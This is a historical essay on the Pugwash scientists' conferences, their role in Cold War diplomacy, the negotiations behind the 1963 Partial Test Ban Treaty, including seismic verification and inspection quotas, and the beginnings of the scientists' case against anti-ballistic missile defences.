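Soviet leaders quickly found a use for Pugwash. In the summer of 1957 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Party's Central Committee that scientists abroad were increasingly demanding an end to nuclear tests, which was also Soviet policy. The committee ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash and a large conference of Soviet scientists. By early September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars had met in Moscow, where the chemist Nikolai Semenov said that they and their government held the same view.

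Soviet participants travelled with written directives. Those for Lac Beauport ran to twelve pages and explained how to use Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as an argument for a test ban. Delegates were to describe fallout from bombs as a danger to health but civil nuclear power as harmless. For the Austrian conference, they had orders to seek condemnation of American and British military action in the Middle East. Topchiev also read out a telegram from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, which some Western scientists took as proof that their Soviet colleagues just repeated the official line. By his own account, Topchiev persuaded them that it showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on their government.

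Topchiev had every reason to say so, but Lüscher finds some truth in it. At Lac Beauport, Leo Szilard had suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks on disarmament. Topchiev put the idea to Khrushchev that June, with the support of Igor Kurchatov and the minister in charge of the nuclear programme, and the Party leadership approved it the same month. The talks did not take place in 1958, but Szilard, a private American citizen, had got a proposal to the top of the Soviet government in about ten weeks. Few American scientists could have done the same with their own president. Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength", meaning that scientists in a centralised dictatorship were less free to disagree with their rulers but could reach them more easily. The Party's control gave Western officials good reason to distrust Pugwash, but it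 also allowed proposals made there to reach the Kremlin.

Topchiev could also obstruct that route. In 1959 he forwarded a letter and a paper in which Szilard argued that a balance of terror could keep the peace. Topchiev warned the Central Committee that the paper amounted to a "cynical price list of cities" for mutual destruction and advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev did not reply to the letter.

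When Rabinowitch went to see George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, in Washington in March 1960, Kistiakowsky told him he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". Rubinson cannot tell whether fear of communism contributed to his doubts. Rabinowitch also surveyed colleagues, and of the 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who responded, 13 opposed the meetings. Their reasons included distrust of Soviet intentions and doubts that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament at all.

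The most damaging attack came from Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, whose Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff analysis of the conferences in May 1961. Dodd portrayed them as "communist conclaves" at which Western scientists were no match for Soviet colleagues bound by Party dogma. Much of the evidence came from friendly coverage of Pugwash in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*. Dodd was right that the Soviet delegates were not free agents, as the directives in the Moscow archives confirm. He had a much weaker case for treating the Americans as dupes, since they knew this and thought the meetings worthwhile anyway. His report did little harm at first, because by then Wiesner was working in the White House for Eisenhower's successor, John F. Kennedy.

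British officials had a more personal reason for suspicion. Russell, Rotblat and Powell opposed their government's hydrogen bomb, objected to the secrecy around it and disputed official assurances that fallout was harmless. Kraft and colleagues describe them as political outsiders whom the government and the nuclear establishment distrusted. The three also could not claim to speak for British scientists as a whole. When Rotblat polled British scientists, 48 per cent favoured Pugwash, 27 per cent opposed it and the rest were indifferent. Some did not want to be involved in anything political.

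By 1963 British officials were also curious about how they might use the meetings. Before that year's conference in Dubrovnik, the Foreign Office asked who the American participants were and whether Washington planned to introduce official views into the discussion. The embassy replied that American officials were "very relaxed", but hoped that the scientists would move from disarmament to uncontroversial subjects such as economic development. Rubinson concludes that both governments thought Pugwash a communist mouthpiece and hoped to turn it into a Western one. The exchange is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, but it does suggest that officials thought the conference important enough to try to influence.

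### The break with Cyrus Eaton

Eaton was the easiest target for anyone who suspected Pugwash of communist sympathies. He campaigned for trade with the Soviet Union, hosted Khrushchev in 1959 and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. He was also hard to replace. He paid for the three conferences in Canada and gave $10,000 of the roughly $24,000 that the organisers raised privately for the 1958 conference in Austria. His assistant, Betty Royon, handled the administration, and she and her helpers processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers at Lac Beauport alone. The organisers held the 1959 conference at Baden, near Vienna, without Eaton's money or staff, and Rotblat thought it less effective, probably because it was badly organised.

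The American members of the Continuing Committee had been complaining about Eaton's publicity since 1957. In September 1960 Eaton told a news agency that the next session of "his" conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and his colleagues Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to Sachse, they wrote that Eaton had not initiated the conferences or had any say in their content, and that he could attend future conferences as a guest but not pay for them. They explained that Soviet colleagues had offered to host because all the earlier conferences had been in the West.

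The break left the American group short of money, though it was not quite complete. The $35,805 the group had in September 1962 included $1,200 from Eaton. In 1963 the group approached about thirty foundations, and at least half turned it down. Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who raised the money, wrote that June that the group had "practically no funds at hand".

More respectable donors could also make demands. After the Moscow conference, the Americans asked the Ford Foundation to fund a 1961 conference in Vermont. Rubinson reports that the foundation's representatives wanted more "reliable" leaders than Rabinowitch, such as the biochemist Paul Doty. The group made no changes but still received the money. Elsewhere, the host country's academy of sciences generally paid for conferences in the 1960s. This was steadier than depending on one rich man, but it tied the meetings more closely to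 governments.

### Moscow, 1960

The sixth conference opened in Moscow on 27 November 1960, less than three weeks after Kennedy's election. The organisers had planned it for April and then for September, but postponed it, according to Rotblat mainly because of the American campaign. It had also survived a serious crisis in May, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and Khrushchev called off a meeting with Eisenhower. Topchiev wrote to the Continuing Committee urging its members to speak out against American policy. Rabinowitch replied that they were all unhappy about the setback and wanted to keep the network going.

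The Soviet delegation was by far the largest yet. It included the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, the physicist Petr Kapitsa and Anatolii Aleksandrov, who had succeeded Kurchatov as head of the Institute of Atomic Energy. The Americans included Doty, who had connections to the president's science advisers, and Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Wiesner reported directly to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In 1987 he wrote that the contacts he had made at Pugwash meetings were "very important" to his work in the White House. He was recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier, but he was at least in a position to know.

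Accounts of the mood in Moscow differ. The official statement described "a cordial and constructive atmosphere". In their internal report, the Soviet delegates wrote that American accusations had shaped the conference from the beginning, and named Doty as a frequent offender. Lüscher points out that the delegates needed to show the Party that they had defended its policies, so they had reason to exaggerate the quarrels, just as there was reason to leave them out of the public statement. Afterwards a smaller group of Americans and Soviets held the kind of unofficial talks Szilard had proposed in 1958. These became a regular study group, which later discussed missile defence.

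Kraft and Sachse treat the Moscow conference as an important step in changing Western officials' minds. Suspicion remained, but governments began to see the meetings as a way to learn what the other side thought, and sent their own people. Henry Kissinger, the economist Walt Rostow, and the senior British government scientists John Cockcroft and Solly Zuckerman all attended conferences in these years. Pugwash, which had begun as a protest against government policy, was becoming a form of Track II diplomacy that some government advisers found useful.

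Messages from heads of state became a regular part of the opening ceremonies. Kraft and colleagues take them as a sign that governments found Pugwash valuable and credible, but greetings are only talk, the first level of official response.

President Lyndon Johnson's later refusal to send Pugwash a greeting is more revealing, because it shows that associating with the conferences was itself a political risk. They could therefore offer officials little political cover. Kennedy had sent greetings, and Johnson sent one to a conference in India in early 1964. That September Wiesner and Doty cabled from Czechoslovakia to ask for another. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of a repeated blessing. A State Department official had told Bundy that a message might hurt Johnson in an election year because of criticism in Congress.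 Johnson had good reason to remember Dodd's attacks, since he once said that he would be "destroyed" if Dodd ever accused him of being soft on communism.

### The price of access

Some of the founders disliked what Pugwash had become. In 1960 Russell helped form the Committee of 100, a British group that used civil disobedience against nuclear weapons. Rabinowitch later said that Pugwash had been "much too tame" for him. Kraft and Sachse write that in the early 1960s the Continuing Committee also came to see Szilard and the American chemist Linus Pauling, a signatory of the manifesto, as troublesome, and that both became less involved.

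There is a good case that access to officials made Pugwash more moderate. In 1955 the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had asked governments to recognise that they could no longer use war for any purpose. Within a decade or so the conferences had accepted nuclear deterrence as part of their approach to disarmament, which brought them close to the position Churchill had defended in Parliament in 1955. According to the historian Akira Kurosaki, whose work Kraft and colleagues summarise, this angered many people in Japan, who thought it turned the "balance of terror" into an "axiom of peace".

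Kraft and Sachse themselves give a more favourable account, in which the leaders of Pugwash were not naive about Soviet control or their own governments' motives, and accepted the resulting contradictions in order to work across the two blocs. Scientists who distrusted each other's governments could be useful to each other if each had someone at home to report to. A conference of independent critics could have issued bolder statements, but its members would have found it much harder to get a message to Khrushchev or Kennedy.

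The quarrel over the conference in Czechoslovakia doesn't fully fit either account. One of its working groups had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat, complained to Feld that the conference had served Soviet propaganda, and a colleague at the US arms control agency agreed. Rubinson interprets their letters as an implied offer of better treatment if the American group could keep the Soviets quiet. Feld admitted that he took a more "establishment" attitude than usual at the next conference, in Venice in 1965. But Pugwash kept criticising American policy, particularly in Vietnam, and Thompson still complained. Rubinson concludes that the American group gave up some of its influence to protect its independence.

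They also had to worry about looking too close to Washington. Some on the European left suspected American manipulation, and Pauling claimed, without evidence, that the CIA had given Pugwash $100,000 in 1961. When newspapers revealed in 1967 that the CIA had secretly funded many academic and cultural groups, Feld was relieved to find that the foundations the agency used as fronts had rejected his requests for money. He joked that the CIA must have thought Pugwash "too unreliable or too ineffectual".

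Up to 1963, at least, Pugwash's growing moderation is hard to separate from its access to governments, because the same decisions produced both. Someone like Wiesner could attend more easily once the organisers had dropped Eaton and kept their arguments out of the newspapers. But people with careers in government were also likely to prefer limits on weapons to the abolition of war. Accepting more moderate aims in return for access was worthwhile only if these people then changed what their governments did.

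Several historians believe the Pugwash conferences influenced government policy. Kai-Henrik Barth calls Pugwash the most important transnational effort by scientists under Khrushchev and his successor, Leonid Brezhnev. He credits it with ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially in the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Evangelista says it helped prepare the 1972 ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. Rubinson believes the American group was most influential around the 1963 test ban.

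Some participants were more modest about what the conferences achieved. In 1967 Rotblat described Pugwash as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up. The same year the American physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime participant, wrote that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", though he conceded that they had educated some very important people.

The best-known endorsement of Pugwash came in 1995, when it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat. The Nobel Committee honoured "their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics" and eventually to eliminate those arms. Kraft and Sachse see the prize as a sign of Pugwash's lasting relevance to arms control. It is weak evidence on whether any particular treaty depended on Pugwash, because the committee was rewarding efforts, some of them nearly forty years old. Feld said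 in 1981 that during the détente that followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Pugwash had seemed "less and less interesting, because there were a lot of channels for discussion". If he was right, the best place to look for its influence is the years before the test ban, when American and Soviet officials had fewer other ways to talk.

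## Scientists and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The treaty was the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War, according to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), a study of the negotiations.

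British Pugwash writes that the Pugwash conferences "have been widely credited with laying the foundations" for the treaty. Whether they deserve the credit depends partly on what other scientists were doing. While Pugwash participants talked privately with Soviet colleagues, Linus Pauling and others warned the public about fallout, and a small group of scientists advised President Eisenhower from inside the government. A few people, such as Jerome Wiesner, took more than one of these approaches, but the three approaches affected the treaty quite differently.

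### Fallout in milk and baby teeth

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) explains in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk to a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, that roughly half the radioactivity from a large explosion such as Castle Bravo came down in the surrounding region. The rest rose into the stratosphere and settled around the world over the following years.

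People worried most about strontium-90, which loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years. It falls on pasture, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Because the body treats strontium much like calcium, some of it ends up in the children's growing bones and teeth. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers collected children's baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. According to von Hippel, this did much to focus public attention on the problem. The Bravo test would have frightened people without any help from scientists, but parents in Missouri could not see or taste strontium-90 and would not have known it was in the milk unless someone had measured it.

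Pauling organised the scientists' protest. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists in dozens of countries. They asked for an immediate international agreement to stop testing, and argued that every test added radiation that would damage people's health and cause serious defects in children in later generations.

Scientists disagreed about how many people fallout would harm. Large doses of radiation cause cancer, but fallout gave most people very small doses, whose effects nobody could measure directly. If the risk is proportional to the dose, even a tiny risk to each of three billion people adds up to many deaths, but if doses below some threshold are harmless, fallout may cause almost none. Pauling assumed proportional harm, as did Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Both concentrated on carbon-14, which takes more than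 5,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, and estimated that it would cause millions of genetic defects and cancers, mostly in people who would not be born for centuries.

The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics, although its own internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued that the danger was slight. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study in which American government health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. If that estimate is right, the commission's denials were badly wrong. The study cannot confirm or refute Pauling's figure of millions, because it covers only one country and his figure extends thousands of years into the future.

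The alarm had reached President Eisenhower by May 1954, when he complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" and suggested that accepting a moratorium would put pressure on the Russians. Adlai Stevenson, his Democratic opponent in 1956, campaigned for a test ban. But Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials insisted that the country needed tests to stay ahead, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. For four years public alarm led to little more than talk, the first level of official response.

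### Eisenhower's science advisers and the Geneva experts

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and gave his Science Advisory Committee a larger role. He now had technical advice from people who did not run the weapons programme.

In March 1958, a panel under one of them, the physicist Hans Bethe, recommended a test ban on grounds of military advantage, which Strauss could not dismiss as sentimental. The panel expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapons by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve an American lead. It also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify a ban well enough to keep the Soviet Union from improving its weapons much by cheating, except for small ones.

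Four days after Bethe's report, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests and called on the West to do the same. This embarrassed Washington. In April the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed with Khrushchev to have scientists study whether anyone could police a ban.

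This Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and examined ways of detecting explosions from air samples, sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. The delegates concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection.

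On 22 August, a day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year, starting when negotiations opened on 31 October. Strauss, who was furious, wrote in a note that Eisenhower had told him the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". The moratorium began after what CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls "many hurried tests" and lasted until September 1961.

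There is a good case that Eisenhower would not have stopped testing when he did without his official science advisers. Public alarm and the Soviet announcement gave him reasons to stop, but he had wanted to improve America's image since 1954 and had done nothing about it. In 1958 he also had scientists who told him that a ban was safe and workable, which gave him political cover against his own weapons experts. The three governments changed their negotiating positions, the third level on the scale, and stopped testing for almost three years. But they signed nothing, and Khrushchev later argued that he could not have broken an agreement by testing again because none had existed.

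### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The advisers had been too confident about underground tests. A seismometer records movements of the ground, including faint ones from events thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement to arrive at any station is a push. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other. Each block pushes the rock in front of it and pulls the rock behind it, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. If several stations record a clear pull as the first movement, the event was an earthquake. An event tens of kilometres down was also an earthquake, because nobody can bury a bomb that deep.

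These tests can rule out a bomb but cannot prove that an event was one, because an earthquake will look like a bomb if every station with a readable signal happens to record a push. Seismologists are therefore left with a number of "unidentified events" that they cannot rule out.

A government that wants to detect smaller tests has to examine many more earthquakes, with worse evidence about each. Earthquakes become roughly ten times more common with each one-point drop in magnitude, and the faint first movement of the ground is easily lost in the shaking from wind, traffic and ocean waves.

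Hardtack II, an American series of underground tests in late 1958, seemed to make the problem worse. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests concluded from the data that earthquakes would be much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought, and Eisenhower's science advisers announced this in January 1959. Dulles feared that the Soviets would see a "breach of faith". The Soviets objected to the figures, and they turned out to be right. The office had estimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "too high by a significant factor", but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years.

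Teller also argued that a country could cheat by muffling its tests. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out the theory that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity shakes the surrounding rock far less. In principle, a 100-kiloton test could produce the signal of a half-kiloton one. Robert Bacher, who reviewed the idea for the government in 1959, pointed out that even a ten-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, the volume of a cube 100 metres on each side. He could not fault the theory, but he doubted that anyone would dig such a hole.

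In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, briefed Eisenhower using the mistaken earthquake figures. He said inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 events a year to have any real chance of catching a series of small Soviet tests. The briefing helped convince Eisenhower that he could not get the complete ban his science advisers had helped persuade him to seek. He concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

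### How many inspections?

Inspectors could check an unidentified event by visiting the site to look for signs of drilling or traces of radioactivity. They could not visit every site, so the Americans proposed inspecting a sample. In early 1960 the Americans suggested banning only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. They expected around 100 unidentified Soviet events a year above that level and wanted to inspect a fifth of them. Khrushchev had already accepted the idea of a small annual quota, but he considered the number a political choice that did not need a scientific basis.

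The two sides made the following offers of inspections per year on Soviet territory.

| | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Most of these figures come from Burr and Montford. Time's *world test ban chronology* records the Soviet withdrawal of November 1961, when Moscow said the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984) gives the final American figure of seven. President Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five.

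The American negotiator Arthur Dean (1963) wrote in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that Soviet scientists claimed their country had no more than 60 unidentified seismic events a year, while the Americans thought there were more. At one inspection for every five events, 60 events meant 12 inspections and 100 meant 20. By late 1962, a government research programme called VELA had found that the Soviet Union had fewer confusing small earthquakes than Washington had believed, so Dean could lower the American demand to eight or ten inspections. He thought two or three would be useless because the West would never dare use its last inspection and would argue endlessly over whether to use the one before it.

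A rough calculation supports him. Suppose there are 60 unidentified events in a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. With three inspections they have about a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and with ten about 61 per cent. Inspectors could improve those odds by using intelligence reports to decide where to look. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, had written in 1959 that an inspection had only a "very small" probability of success. If that was still true in 1963, the difference between three and seven inspections hardly justified losing a treaty.

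The governments had other reasons for caring about the number. Eisenhower had said in 1959 that inspection would put "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union, so Khrushchev had grounds to suspect espionage. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where conservatives in both parties already thought his terms too lenient.

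Better science could shrink this disagreement but not remove it. Brown reported that Soviet scientists at the 1959 technical talks accepted the American theory of muffled explosions in private and then denied it in the public sessions.

### The black boxes

While visiting Moscow in December 1961, Pauling had already written to Khrushchev suggesting that the Soviet government invite American and British seismologists to work with Soviet ones. The letter is now at Oregon State University (1961).

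The Pugwash proposal was meant to reduce the number of on-site inspections. At the tenth conference, in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement describing a large network of automatic seismic stations in sealed containers. An international authority would periodically collect the containers, check them and analyse their records. With enough stations near the earthquake zones, seismologists could correctly identify more earthquakes, and the authority would "need to request very few on-site inspections", according to the statement quoted in FAS (1962), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. The idea was not entirely new. FAS noted that American negotiators had once suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed ones, and US officials had discussed "black box" stations in May 1960.

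Khrushchev took up the scheme within three weeks. In a private letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), he described it as "a sort of mechanical control without men" and offered to accept two or three stations on Soviet soil, with others near the borders of the nuclear states. He was encouraged that prominent Americans at the conference had approved, and concluded that "the scientists are already in agreement".

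Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with two former ambassadors to Moscow, Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, and taped the conversation. In *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, the transcript by Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues, Bohlen asks whether Khrushchev has ever offered such stations before, and Thompson seems to think not. Bohlen adds that some natural events look just like nuclear ones on any instrument, which was why the United States wanted inspections. When Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, joined them later, Kennedy asked him how to answer the Soviet arguments but did not tell him that Khrushchev had written.

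Kennedy replied on 8 October that the Pugwash suggestions were interesting, but that his scientists wanted many more than two or three stations, plus a modest number of inspections (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). The British government took much the same view. Macmillan told the Commons in November that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified events but would not "dispose of the need for verification" (newspaper report, Papers Past). A minister repeated the point in December (Hansard, 1962).

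On 19 December Khrushchev named three sites for the stations and again accepted two or three inspections a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, answered that none of the sites was in the most active earthquake zones, where stations would be most useful, and asked for several around Kamchatka and Tashkent. He also wrote that the Americans who had signed the Pugwash statement spoke only for themselves and had not discussed it with responsible officials, and that "none were seismologists". In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations but would not raise the number of inspections. He said he had offered those only because Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, which Dean denied. The talks in New York that month failed.

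The participants disagreed about whose idea the boxes were. Khrushchev credited the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney, while Kennedy had heard they were a Soviet proposal. By December Joseph Rotblat was writing to the New York Times to correct Henry Kissinger's account of the scheme, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635*.

The episode is still some of the best evidence of Pugwash's direct influence. Six scientists signed a paper, and within a month Khrushchev had cited it as his reason for changing a Soviet negotiating position. He presumably liked the paper because it promised verification without foreigners, which he had always wanted. He might have found another way to offer the same thing, but he had not offered it before. He was wrong, though, to take the Americans at Pugwash as a sign of what Washington would accept. They spoke only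 for themselves, which made it easy both for them to agree with their Soviet colleagues and for Kennedy to disown them.

### Why the treaty came in 1963

The treaty of August 1963 did not provide for black boxes or inspections. It left out underground tests, and the signatories could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water with instruments outside each other's territory, so they did not need the Pugwash scheme. This seriously weakens the claim that the 1962 conference laid the treaty's foundations.

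The partial ban was also an older idea. John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for one in January 1959, and Eisenhower proposed a version to Khrushchev that April. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed another in September 1961. On 27 August 1962, a week before the Pugwash conference opened, their governments put forward a full draft treaty for a partial ban alongside one for a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev rejected these proposals or attached a condition that the West would not accept, usually that underground tests stop too. Since the West was already willing to accept a partial ban, the main question is why Khrushchev dropped his condition in the summer of 1963.

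The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the usual explanation for the treaty, probably made an agreement more attractive but didn't make the old terms easier to accept. It frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and both wrote afterwards that they wanted progress on testing. But the New York talks failed three months later, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would add "not a single one" to his offer of inspections. He also dismissed the Western scientists who favoured inspection as part of a plan to bring in spies.

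Khrushchev's quarrel with China fits the timing better. By mid-1963 the two Communist powers were close to an open break, and China was preparing to test its first bomb. A test ban would isolate Beijing. The Soviet foreign minister's wife, Lidiya Gromyko, told an American diplomat at a reception that a ban would let Moscow call the Chinese "to account" when they tested. The CIA thought that Khrushchev also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and to relax tensions in Europe so that he could cut defence spending. Kennedy also worried about China, and about the prospect of 15 to 25 nuclear powers. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised him that a ban would probably favour the United States because it was ahead in several kinds of weapon, much as Bethe's panel had argued in 1958.

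Kennedy called for a fresh start in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963 and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing. Khrushchev praised the speech, and on 2 July he publicly proposed a partial ban without the moratorium on underground tests. The negotiators met him in Moscow on 15 July, settled the main point at once, and initialled the text ten days later.

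The role of public pressure is harder to judge, because it had been high for years without producing a treaty. In October 1961 the UN General Assembly urged Khrushchev not to explode his 50-megaton bomb, but he exploded it anyway. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962 despite protests. They worried him enough that he asked for a Nevada test to come last in the series, in case someone photographed the mushroom cloud, but he did not cancel it.

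Even so, the public's fears best explain why the treaty banned the tests that spread fallout but allowed those that mostly did not. Kennedy had told Khrushchev in October 1962 that explosions in the three environments were the ones that caused "grave concern to all peoples of the world", and in Moscow Khrushchev said that a partial ban met the demands of world opinion. In History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*, the historian Lawrence Wittner credits public protest with both the moratorium of 1958 and Kennedy's retreat from atmospheric testing. He notes that Kennedy's private emissary to Khrushchev was Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, the main American campaign against testing. Cousins also supplied some of the language of the American University speech. Public support mattered again that September, when the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes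 to 19.

Von Hippel uses the treaty as his first example of a general rule that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. The test ban supports this rule reasonably well. Pauling had no access to Eisenhower, but he and the scientists who measured strontium-90 helped create a public that Eisenhower and Kennedy could not ignore. Sakharov had access to Khrushchev but no engaged public behind him, and Khrushchev ignored his pleas for fewer large tests. The rule fits Bethe and Killian less well, because they persuaded a president in private, although he was already looking for a way to answer world opinion. It also explains little about the treaty's timing, which depended on China and on Kennedy and Khrushchev.

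There is a weaker case that Pugwash contributed indirectly. Wiesner's contacts with Soviet scientists may have helped him advise Kennedy, and years of meetings may have made each side's arguments familiar to the other. In a 1972 report, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, listed the test ban among the agreements that had resulted from Pugwash proposals, though he had an interest in saying so, according to Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. But the treaty does not include the proposal that Pugwash is best known for. Kennedy and Khrushchev would probably have signed much the same text without the conferences, but it is much less clear that they would have had a reason to single out the atmosphere if scientists had not traced fallout into food and bodies.

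### After the treaty

The treaty came into force on 10 October 1963, when the three governments exchanged their final documents, as Khrushchev (1963) noted in a letter to Kennedy that day. Its main effect was to stop the three largest testers from adding fallout to the air. The nuclear powers had exploded more than 500 megatons by the end of 1962. France and China refused to sign. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific by the mid-1970s, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

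The arms race continued underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty only on conditions that included continued testing and better monitoring of the Soviets. Until 1993, the United States kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests, at a total cost of at least $1.6 billion. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Von Hippel calls the treaty "an environmental, not an arms-control Treaty". That is too strong if arms control includes limits on testing, but it fits what happened to the arsenals. The three governments had signed a binding agreement, the fourth level of response, without changing their forces or war plans.

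The treaty may also have made a complete ban harder to get. Underground tests put little strontium-90 into milk, so most people had less reason to protest them. Governments did not sign a comprehensive test ban until 1996.

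## Soviet scientists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air but kept building nuclear missiles. Both also worked on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which were built to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. In Moscow on 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences and so left each country open to attack by the other.

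Von Hippel gives scientists much of the credit for the treaty. He says American scientists convinced Soviet scientists that missile defences would be counterproductive, and the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders. This claim has more evidence behind it than any other claim that unofficial scientists changed a government's position. But the evidence that the Americans persuaded their Soviet colleagues is much better than the evidence that those colleagues persuaded the Kremlin.

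### Why a missile defence could be dangerous

Jack Ruina (1986), in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, recalled that when the United States first planned defences against Soviet bombers, few of the bombers could reach it. Shooting some of them down would have limited the damage, so a defence seemed worth having. Missiles with hydrogen bombs changed this, because each one that got through could destroy a city.

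In the early 1960s American scientists developed an argument that defending cities against missiles would make both sides less safe. The argument rests on strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who helped develop it, thought that anti-ballistic missiles could never seriously protect a population, because an attacker had so many ways to defeat them. But they could frighten the other side's military planners, which would damage stability.

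One argument against missile defences is that they speed up the arms race. Suppose country B has 100 warheads and wants to be able to land 100 on country A, which it thinks is enough to deter an attack. A then builds a defence that stops 80 of every 100. Only 20 of B's warheads would now get through, so B needs 500 to land 100. If a warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, B can afford to build them, and A has paid for a defence without becoming any safer. A may even end up worse off, because nobody can test a defence against a full-scale attack. B's planners have to guess how well it works, and cautious planners will assume that it works well. If B builds 500 warheads because it assumes the defence stops 80 of every 100, but it really stops only 40, then 300 will land.

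Defences also increase the advantage of striking first. Suppose now that B has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, A has enough interceptors to stop 80 warheads, and a surprise attack by A would destroy 900 of B's missiles on the ground. The number of warheads that land on A then depends on who attacks first.

| | A has no defence | A can stop 80 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| B strikes first with all 1,000 missiles | 1,000 | 920 |
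| A strikes first and B fires its remaining 100 | 100 | 20 |

The defence is almost useless if A waits to be attacked, but it stops most of the retaliation if A attacks first. Without the defence, A would expect 100 warheads in return for a first strike and would presumably be deterred. B can work this out too, so in a crisis it might fear that A was about to attack, and might fire its own missiles before it lost them.

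Gell-Mann thought that defending a large city was destabilising, but that defending a missile base was stabilising, because it helps the missiles survive a first strike and so makes such a strike less attractive.

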